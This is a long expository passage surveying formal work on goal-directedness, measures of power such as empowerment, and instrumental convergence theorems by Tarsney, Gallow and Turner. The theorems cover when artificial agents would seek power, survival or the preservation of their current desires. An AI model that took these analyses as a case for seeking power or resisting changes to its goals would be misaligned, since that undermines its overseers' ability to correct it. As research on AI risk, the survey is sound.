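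Predicting that the mouse will always go to the cheese would treat a fifth of its moves as impossible. MacDermott and colleagues want to allow for imperfect agents that have goals, so they construct a range of model mice with the same goal and different levels of competence. For each expected utility that a mouse could achieve, the model is the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which is why their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

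The most random policy assumes the least beyond the goal and the level of competence. A real mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding when the cheese is on the right and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the left. The model mouse succeeds 80% of the time on both sides, because wanting cheese doesn't explain a preference for one side.

The score of a policy π for a utility function u is

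MEGᵤ(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here m is one of the model policies, and m(a | s) is the probability it gives to the action a that the agent takes in situation s. There are n available actions, so random guessing gives each one a probability of 1/n. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

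When there is a single decision, each model policy has the form

m(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b)),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a in that situation and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. If β is negative, it tends to choose bad ones.

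For the mouse, β = log 2 gives a model that goes to the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. This is the best predictor, and its average accuracy is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing has an accuracy of log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, which gives an accuracy of 0 and a score of 0.69.

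Other levels of competence fit the first mouse less well. A model that goes to the cheese 90% of the time would give 0.15, and one that goes 60% of the time would give 0.10. Orseau and colleagues average over error rates, but MacDermott and colleagues use only the best-fitting level of competence. When there are many decisions, a computer can find this level by raising β when the model's utility is lower than the real agent's and lowering β when it is higher, until the two are equal.

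The score also measures evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. Each move by the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is after cheese rather than moving at random, so ten moves multiply the odds by about 1,000. Ten moves by the 80% mouse typically multiply them by about 7. More decisions allow more evidence, so raw scores are comparable only between agents that face a similar number of decisions of similar size.

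Doubling all the utilities, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged, as it should. A policy that acts at random always scores 0, and so does any policy whose decisions cannot affect the supposed goal.

A simpler approach is to measure how far an agent's behaviour is from the best possible behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such a comparison for agents that had to reach a goal on a grid. They chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and had more obstacles. An agent equally intent on the goal in every grid could show the same pattern, because harder grids also require more ability. MEG partly avoids this problem by fitting the level of competence separately, although an agent too incompetent to do better than chance still scores 0.

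Often the observer doesn't know the goal. MacDermott and colleagues then choose one or more variables that the agent might care about, called the target, and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the observer needs to check only three cases: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent.

Choosing a target that excludes the agent's own actions also rules out the trivial utility function. The twitching creature scores the maximum if the target is its sequence of twitches, but 0 if the target is the amount of food it has and twitching has no effect on food.

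### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the goal in the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind also carries the agent one square up. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for landing on a cliff square and loses 1 for landing on any other square.

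One experiment measured goal-directedness in policies that mixed the best moves with random ones, with the random share ranging from 10% to 90%. With the game's own points as the goal, the score was 2.4 at 10% random moves, 0.20 at 50% and almost zero at 90%. The scores were much higher, at 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09 respectively, when a small neural network searched for the utility function of the agent's position that fitted best.

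The researchers built these policies to earn the game's points, yet a different goal predicted their behaviour much better (26.1 against 2.4). A likely reason is that the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while the policies the researchers built were equally likely to blunder beside the cliff and far from it. A high score for the best-fitting goal is therefore evidence that the agent pursues some goal, but not necessarily that one.

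The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying, since many policies would succeed. The score for the actual goal therefore falls by about half as the goal grows from one square to four, although it rises slightly at the last step. The other column stays high because the best policy consistently heads for the nearest part of the goal. The policy behaves as though those squares were its whole goal, and fewer policies would reach them by accident.

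In the top row, the search found a goal that fits worse than the actual one. The search can miss the best-fitting utility function, so its results are only a lower bound. The worlds are also tiny, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical in large ones.

### When a means looks like a final goal

An agent's final goal may lie years ahead, while an observer sees only the steps towards it. MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem about such steps, which they call pseudo-terminal goals. Let D be the agent's decisions, T the final target and S something in between. If every link between D and T runs through S, then

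MEG for T ≤ MEG for S.

The agent looks at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end.

The proof converts each utility function for the end into one for the means. It gives every value s of the intermediate variable the average utility of what follows from it:

u_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) × u_T(t).

Because all links run through S, the probability P(t | s) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, and every model policy for the end is also a model policy for the means. The observer has at least as many models to choose from when using the means, so the best prediction can't be worse than it is with the end.

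A more detailed target can predict the same behaviour better. Suppose a mouse must choose between three doors, which lead to cheddar, brie and nothing. Both cheeses are equally filling, and the mouse always takes the cheddar. If the target is a full stomach, the best model splits its predictions evenly between the two cheeses, and the mouse scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41. If the target is the kind of food, the model can predict cheddar every time, and the mouse scores log 3 = 1.10.

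The condition that *every* link must run through S is demanding. Suppose someone carries an umbrella on wet days and sunglasses on sunny ones, and half the days are wet. They score the maximum of 0.69 if the target is comfort, but 0 if the target is which of the two they carry, because a fixed taste for either one predicts their choice no better than a coin toss. The condition fails here because the weather affects both the decision and the comfort, which links them by a route that doesn't run through the object carried.

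A complete description of the world tomorrow meets the condition for anything that happens next week. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to wait indefinitely to find evidence of a distant goal. But tomorrow's bank balance is only a small part of tomorrow's world, and for most goals it will not meet the condition.

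### Resources as the target

We can apply MacDermott and colleagues' measure to the loose sense of "maximiser", which they do not discuss, by making resources the target. For example, an observer could choose the money an agent has at the end of the year and ask how well some utility function of that sum predicts the agent's decisions.

Predictability alone is not enough to define goal-directed behaviour, because an agent that reliably throws its money away is as predictable as one that reliably keeps it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a policy that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative when a policy does worse than random choice.

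Two restrictions give the right result for the loose sense. The utility function must rise with the agent's resources, and β must be at least 0, meaning that the model's competence is no worse than random. Both are necessary, because a rising utility function with a negative β would fit the agent that throws money away, and so would a falling one with a positive β.

The definition is then as follows. *Over a given period and set of options, an agent looks like a maximiser in the loose sense to the extent that its choices are easier to predict, compared with random guessing, on the supposition that it pursues more resources and nothing else with some degree of competence.*

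The effect is easiest to see when the agent has only two options, to keep a coin or to throw it away.

| How often the agent keeps the coin | Original score | Score with both restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 | 0 |

The observer uses a utility function to predict the agent's behaviour, but the agent need not contain one. A miser, a careful household and a program that follows a list of savings rules can therefore all score well. The hermit who gives away furniture scores 0. The household's score is high while it saves and falls when it starts to spend.

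The theorem identifies one situation in which agents with different final goals must look alike. Suppose three fund managers each invest for a year and then give the proceeds to a cause, one to making paperclips, one to building hospitals and one to restoring cathedrals. If their decisions are linked to these causes only through the final sum, and each cause gains from every extra pound, then each manager scores at least as high for money as for their own cause. A fourth manager who valued money for its own sake could leave exactly the same record, so other tests are needed to tell whether a manager pursues money as a means or as an end.

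Few agents meet the theorem's condition that none of their decisions serve their cause directly. If the hospital manager can also invest in firms that build hospitals cheaply, some decisions do, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also assumes that more money helps each cause, which is much of what the thesis of instrumental convergence is supposed to establish.

The score depends heavily on what the observer counts as a resource. A paperclip-making agent that spends all its money on steel and factories appears to waste resources if the target is cash, but to accumulate them effectively if the target includes machinery. A chess program scores 0 for money, which its moves cannot affect, but would probably score well if its pieces counted as resources, since keeping them usually helps it win. If the target is so detailed that it records every transaction, it comes close to recording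 the agent's actions, and almost any consistent behaviour gets a high score.

The CliffWorld results also suggest that achieving an outcome is weak evidence of pursuing it when most policies would have had the same result. An investor who grows rich in a market where nearly every investment doubles, for example, has shown little sign of trying to. The observer has to know what other choices would have led to. MacDermott and colleagues state this as a general limitation, since nobody can compute the score from a record of behaviour alone. The calculation also requires trying other policies in the same environment, which is easy for a simulated mouse but would take a good model of the economy for a large company.

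Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a target by comparing two ways a policy could have arisen. Either someone picked a reward function at random and found a nearly optimal policy for it, or they picked the policy itself at random. The more the evidence favours the first origin, the more goal-directed the policy is.

They trained a classifier to tell such policies apart in 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue was whether a policy ever chose to remain in the same state, and the next best was how many states it could reach. Policies rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and reached more states, and other researchers have linked both features to seeking power. This is some evidence that behaviour that looks goal-directed in general also tends to look power-seeking, at least in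 tiny worlds with randomly chosen rewards.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern special cases. If the mouse's grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. They make similar points about a stone that craves cheese but can't move and a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

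MacDermott and colleagues have a good answer to these cases. When an agent's decisions cannot affect the target, all policies have the same expected utility, so the only model is random choice and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this may deal with the stone, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. A tie at 0 means only that the situation provides no evidence of whether the agent is goal-directed. The same holds when the target is a resource. A prisoner with no access to money scores 0 for money, even if they want it.

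Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. An observer can distinguish some of these goals by changing the situation, for instance by offering another kind of food. But the theorem on pseudo-terminal goals implies that a more detailed target never scores lower than a coarser one that depends on it, as the cheddar and brie example showed. An observer who always chose the highest-scoring target would therefore tend towards ever finer descriptions. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as a possible remedy, but they do not build it into the measure.

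Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If the two compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do and what the other expects. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for resources because other agents often want them too. An observer can treat the second mouse's habits as part of the first one's environment, but the resulting score may not hold if those habits change. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own measure, which can give two almost identical policies very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the world.

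In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take the general objection further. They argue that an observer must choose a reference frame before deciding whether something is an agent at all. The frame sets where the thing's boundary lies, what counts as causing its own actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, someone who uses a stick may count as an agent with or without the stick, depending on the activity, and a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

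Dennett argues that how well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we can choose whether to adopt it, so goals don't exist only in the eye of the beholder. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they don't notice that many other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he adds that two observers can be right about different patterns in the same data. In his example, Jones and Brown both get rich by betting, though Jones relies on a simple pattern that often fails and Brown on a complicated one that seldom does.

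This reply works for MEG too. Two observers who agree on the target, the options and the environment should calculate the same score. MacDermott and colleagues regard the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard consider it a measure of how well a model fits a system, and say they don't object to using such measures in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the choice of variables is arbitrary.

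An observer who can see an agent's internal states can impose further requirements. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, would count a machine as an agent if someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs that change correctly with new information, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs may still be false, and the goal is part of the interpretation. Examining the internal states may not reveal the goal directly, either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second program that examined only the networks' internal numbers could not identify which task each had learned.

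For the loose sense, the choice of target depends partly on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know whether a company is accumulating resources has a reason to use resources as the target, even if another target might fit the company's behaviour better. The observer still has to decide what to count and over what period. Money and land come in amounts, but power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, has no obvious unit, so an observer who wants to use it as the target must first find a way to measure it.

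## Power as a wider choice of outcomes

The simplest way to measure an agent's power is to count its resources, such as money, land or machines, which an observer can do without knowing what the agent wants. But resources give power only through what they allow their owner to do, and a large stock can allow very little. The philosopher Peter Morriss called reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". The political scientist Keith Dowding replied in 2008 that this reduction is not a fallacy if we measure the resources relationally.

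Suppose one traveller has £10,000 on a small island whose only ferry goes to a single port, and another has £50 at a railway station where tickets to seven cities cost £50 or less. Both can also stay where they are. If all that matters is where each of them sleeps tonight, the richer traveller has two outcomes to choose from and the poorer one has eight.

### Empowerment

The poorer traveller scores higher on empowerment, a measure Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Their companion paper, *Empowerment*, starts from three things that seem good to have: sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Each gives its owner more options. An agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same result has no control, so counting actions would not properly measure its options.

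Empowerment instead treats an agent's actions as a message and what the agent later senses as the message received. It is the largest amount of information that could get through:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before we know the actions, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. The maximum is over all probability distributions on A. Empowerment is therefore high when an agent's actions could make a large and reliable difference to what it senses.

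In a predictable world, each sequence of actions has one result, so H(S | A) = 0. H(S) is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. *Empowerment*, a review by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), uses this to show that empowerment in such a world is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. The island traveller has log₂ 2 = 1 bit and the railway traveller log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Unreliable results lower empowerment. A lever with two settings gives 1 bit if it always works, but only 0.53 bits if it does the opposite one time in ten.

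Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless grid that can move one square at a time or stay put. The agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A fixed box in its way lowers this slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. Being able to push the box doesn't raise empowerment if the agent can't sense the box.

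That last result shows how much the measure depends on the agent's senses. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect of this, the ability adds nothing to their empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it. An outside observer who cares about effects the agent can't sense would have to count a different set of states.

Salge and colleagues use empowerment to state a hypothesis that closely resembles the loose sense of "maximiser". They suggest that evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, behave *as if* they were maximising their empowerment, though the organisms need not calculate it. They do not regard the evidence as conclusive. They also note that empowerment is of limited use in artificial agents, because an agent that maximises it will not seek out a desired state that leaves the agent with few options.

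Empowerment can also be high when none of the options are useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot that controls which of the person's actions work. Under one robot policy, seven switches work but the way to every goal is blocked. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

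By this measure, the person has much more empowerment with the useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, but counting only final states gives the same ranking, since the switches have 64 possible arrangements, compared with five possible endings in the other case.

An alternative is to count the goals that an agent could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose the measure

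W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the agent's chance of achieving goal g if it tried, and the sum covers every goal on a list. (They allow other exponents, but suggest 2 when every history fulfils exactly one goal.) An agent that can be sure of achieving any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. Squaring the chances rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. On this measure the person has 2 bits when all four goals are open, and the lowest possible score when only the switches work.

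The observer doesn't need to know which goal on the list an agent has, but someone has to choose which goals to list. If the list included every arrangement of the switches, the person might score higher with the switches than without them. Counting every outcome as a goal makes the choice of list matter less, but it doesn't make the two kinds of measure equivalent. In 1,000 randomly generated worlds of this kind, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked states by empowerment and by how achievable the goals were. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean they were identical.

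### Random agents and three strengths of convergence

These measures assign a number to every situation, but we can't tell from the numbers whether agents with different final goals would choose the situation that scores higher. Tarsney (2025) starts from this question in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and compares situations without using numbers.

An agent in Tarsney's model moves through a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). Each strategy the agent can follow from a position in the tree produces a lottery over the outcomes. A position gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries.

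The agent is a maximiser in the strict sense, but the observer doesn't know its utility function. Tarsney represents this ignorance by treating the function as randomly picked, under three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probability of the function unchanged, so that no outcome is favoured in advance. Every range of utility functions must have a probability above zero. The agent must be almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. A *random agent* is a maximiser with a utility function picked in this way. If two options tie, it chooses between them at random.

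Earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues assumed an agent that adds up rewards over time, whereas Tarsney's agents may value the final outcomes in any way.

Now suppose that some ranking places position P above position Q, and that a random agent must choose between them. The ranking can be convergent in three strengths:

- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose P as Q.
- Strict: the agent is more likely to choose P than Q.
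- Absolute: the agent chooses P with probability 1.

The condition must hold for every pair that the ranking orders and for every way of picking utility functions that the three conditions allow. Tarsney proposes four rankings and proves one proposition about each.

| Proposition | Name of the ranking | P gives more power than Q if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inclusion | P offers every lottery that Q does, and others too | Strict |
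| 2 | Interiority | P offers every lottery that Q does, and every slight variation on it | Absolute |
| 3 | Permuted inclusion | P would include Q if we relabelled Q's outcomes | Weak |
| 4 | Permuted interiority | P would offer all of Q's lotteries and every slight variation on them if we relabelled Q's outcomes | Strict |

### Why more options attract a random agent

Ice cream can illustrate Proposition 1. Suppose an agent chooses between Q, where it gets vanilla, and P, where it can have vanilla or chocolate. An agent that prefers chocolate will choose P. An agent that prefers vanilla can get it either way, so it tosses a coin. Leaving aside agents that like both equally, each preference is equally likely, so a randomly drawn agent chooses P three times in four.

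The general argument has the same two parts. First, P offers everything that Q does, so no agent can do worse at P. Second, some agents do strictly better at P. For any lottery that P offers and Q doesn't, the hyperplane separation theorem shows that at least one utility function rates it above everything at Q. Sufficiently similar utility functions do too, and the second condition gives this group a positive probability. Agents with these utility functions always choose P, and the rest choose P at least half the time, so P is the more likely choice. An agent may still choose Q, because some agents gain nothing from the extra options.

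Proposition 2 removes these ties. Suppose there are three outcomes and Q gives each a probability of 1/3. At P, the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected value of 0.5 at Q and 0.55 at P.

The same reasoning works for any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. P offers the lottery the agent likes best at Q and all slight variations on it, including one that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Any such agent therefore strictly prefers P.

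An agent that strictly prefers P will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Every agent with preferences will do so when P is better by interiority, but only some will when P is better only by inclusion. The agent that wanted vanilla anyway, for example, will not accept any risk.

These two rankings cover several of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom proposed. A dead agent can't influence anything, so its only lottery is whatever happens without it. A living agent could bring about roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival keeps that lottery available and usually adds others. Free information never removes a lottery, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power improve an agent's position by interiority if they raise its chances of success whatever it is trying to do. Tarsney admits that this last claim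 idealises real resources a good deal.

Real choices seldom fit either ranking. Most options open up some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. The permuted rankings are meant to address this by comparing only how much an agent can influence outcomes, regardless of which outcomes those are.

With this change, convergence may be only weak. Suppose the outcomes are Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, and each lottery lists their probabilities in that order. Q offers only the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while P offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of Cardiff and Bangkok, Q's lottery becomes the first of P's two, so P gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok chooses Q, and one that prefers Bangkok to Cardiff chooses P. P's additional lottery makes no difference,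 because only agents that would have chosen P anyway prefer it. P and Q are therefore each chosen with probability one half.

A little flexibility in every direction makes an option more likely to be chosen than an otherwise similar one. Suppose Q offers an 80% chance of Cardiff and 10% for each of the other two, while P offers an 80% chance of Bangkok and 10% for each of the others, and also lets the agent adjust all three chances by up to a percentage point. Agents that much prefer Cardiff still choose Q, so not all agents converge on P. But agents that like Cardiff and Bangkok almost equally choose P because it lets them make adjustments, so P is slightly more likely to be chosen overall. Tarsney proves Proposition 4 by showing that such nearly indifferent agents always exist and always have nonzero probability.

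### Why no complete ranking works

Each of Tarsney's four rankings leaves many pairs of positions unranked. His fifth proposition shows that any ranking that is even weakly convergent must leave some pairs unranked.

An example with four outcomes shows why. Under option one, the agent removes one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3. Under option two, it picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

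An agent might value one bad outcome at 0 and all others at 1. Option one lets the agent remove the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1. Option two leaves a 1/6 probability of the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 5/6, so the agent chooses option one.

An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest makes the opposite choice. It picks option two because that gives its outcome a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 under option one.

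Suppose nearly all random agents belong to the first type, with each outcome equally likely to be the disliked one. This distribution treats the outcomes alike, and it meets the remaining conditions if every other kind of utility function gets a small probability. A random agent then almost certainly chooses option one. If nearly all agents belong to the second type instead, a random agent almost certainly chooses option two. Ranking either option higher therefore fails for one of the two populations, and ranking them equal fails for both.

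Any agent prefers option one exactly when its two middling outcomes are together worth more to it than its best and worst together. An agent that finds most outcomes good wants protection from the worst, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. If utilities above and below the average are equally common, half the agents prefer each option. An observer who knows how common each kind of agent is can again make a prediction, but that prediction depends on knowing something about the agents' goals.

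The numerical measures do rank the two options, but not all in the same order. Tarsney mentions another natural candidate for a measure. It averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set.

| Measure | Option one | Option two |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure, with each outcome as a goal | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |
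| Average highest probability over all sets of outcomes | 0.646 | 0.646 |

All three are reasonable measures of how much an agent can influence what happens, but none can be used to predict what an agent will choose if its goals are unknown. An observer can still use one as the target of a goal-directedness score, as long as they say which, because the same choice may look like pursuing power on one measure and giving it up on another. If an agent chooses a position that offers everything the alternative does and more, the observer can say it chose more power without calculating a number.

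### Absolute power

The difficulty shrinks as an agent comes closer to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has every possible lottery available, so it can always get its favourite outcome. No position is better for any agent, and easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents no longer want different kinds of power.

Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose a third option lets the agent give any one of the four outcomes a 97% probability, leaving 1% for each of the others. This option includes every lottery in option two and every slight variation on those lotteries, so by Proposition 2 every random agent prefers it to option two.

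The comparison with option one is less clear-cut, because option one can rule out an outcome completely. The agent that dislikes a single outcome expects 1 from option one and 0.99 from near-absolute power, so it narrowly prefers option one. Switching would lose it only 0.01, while the agent that likes a single outcome would go from 1/3 to 0.97. Even the first agent would switch if it had mild preferences among the outcomes it likes. If it valued them at 1, 0.95 and 0.9, it would expect 0.95 from option one and about 0.99 from near-absolute power.

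Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis predicts most about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, as some people expect future AI systems to have. It predicts much less in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life. Even an agent that could gain near-absolute power might decline to seek it if the attempt were too risky or required too much sacrifice, or if its prospects were already excellent without it.

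An agent can have power in this sense without having power over anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's power does limit another's, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens.

### What random desires favour

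Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) uses similar tools but reaches more sceptical conclusions. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. For every outcome, the observer expects the same average utility, considers values above and below that average equally likely, and learns nothing about the utility of one outcome from the utility of another. These assumptions are stronger than Tarsney's.

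The outcomes in Gallow's model are also more detailed, because they include what Sia did to reach them. Suppose Sia wants to calculate digits of π and could pause to gather resources. Gallow argues that we shouldn't rule out in advance that she would rather not pause. Carrying on calculating is then a different outcome from any that follows a pause.

If Sia chooses between two acts and has no later decisions to make, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has three or more acts to choose from or later decisions to make.

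The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages tend to be middling, so a gamble is less likely than a sure thing to be the best or worst option. Suppose Sia can choose a certain outcome, a coin toss between two others, or an even draw among four more. If her utilities follow a normal distribution, the certain outcome has about a 38% chance of being her best option, the coin toss 33%, and the four-way draw 29%.

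Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and can first change her desires so that she will certainly take *a*. Changing them allows only one outcome, while keeping them lets her take whichever prize she now prefers. Two of the three possible outcomes therefore require keeping her desires, so if all three are equally promising, the probability that she keeps them is 2/3.

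Finally, Sia tends to favour acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose a different prize is on offer each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. She takes the first prize only if she likes it better than all the others, so she waits nine times in ten.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better thinking. A bias towards having more choices does not imply a bias towards survival, even though the dead make no choices. In Gallow's counterexample, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing may therefore lead to many more decisions, while the safe option leads to none, so Sia is more likely to play if her desires are random.

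In online replies to the paper, Gallow responded to the objection that most random utility functions would make control over the future very valuable, so most agents would gather power early and use it later. Gallow was not at all confident about what random desires would lead to in such a case. The effect of a bias depends on the decision, and nobody has a natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

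Part of the disagreement with Tarsney comes from how finely each side divides outcomes, as in the dispute over whether Omohundro's traveller ends up "back where they started". Inclusion requires P to offer the same lotteries as Q, so some outcomes must be reachable from both. If every outcome includes the choice that led to it, P and Q have no outcomes in common. Inclusion and both kinds of interiority then never apply, and only permuted inclusion, the weakest of the four rankings, can still order the two positions. Tarsney's argument that survival is convergent treats "alive but doing nothing" as the same outcome as "dead" whenever the rest of the world turns out the same, so it doesn't cover agents that prefer either one to the other.

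### Is the result empty?

Gallow also argues that it is too easy to define power in a way that makes convergence true. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then more power is always useful by definition. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if they have no drawbacks, but that doesn't make a superintelligence likely to seek them.

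Defining power as having more options avoids the tautology, but it makes the claim less certain. More options take longer to consider, and having them may make other people resentful. Even useful things may not be worth pursuing. Gallow could do more as a billionaire but is unlikely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

Tarsney replies that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but still informative. Power in Gallow's sense depends on the agent's ends, so an observer who doesn't know those ends can't tell what would count as power. Inclusion and interiority can be used to compare positions without referring to the agent's ends. The propositions also imply that agents will sometimes make sacrifices and take risks to gain power, and they support the more specific claims about survival and information. Idealised results can still be useful. For example,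 economists learn from the theory of infinitely repeated games even though no real game lasts forever.

The reply works better for interiority than for inclusion. A free box of birthday candles adds a few lotteries and removes none, so it increases power by inclusion, as Gallow's joke suggests. It doesn't increase power by interiority, because candles don't improve an agent's chances of everything it might want. Interiority therefore distinguishes all-purpose resources from trinkets. But the proof doesn't settle whether money or computing power improves an agent's chances of *everything*, which is an empirical question.

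The propositions also leave open how far an agent will go to gain power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

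In Tarsney's model, successfully robbing a bank gives the robber many new options but removes every outcome in which they are honest. If honesty is part of the outcome, neither the set of outcomes possible after the robbery nor the set possible without it contains the other, so set inclusion can't predict the choice. Whether the person robs the bank then depends on how much they value honesty compared with what the money would buy.

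## Whether most possible goals favour options and resources

Tarsney and Gallow drew an agent's desires at random and asked what it would choose. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can also count how many possible goals make each option the best. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved theorems about such counts in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021).

### A measure of power based on rewards

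Turner and colleagues' agent acts in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent is in one state and picks an action, which leads to the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on earns a total of

r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

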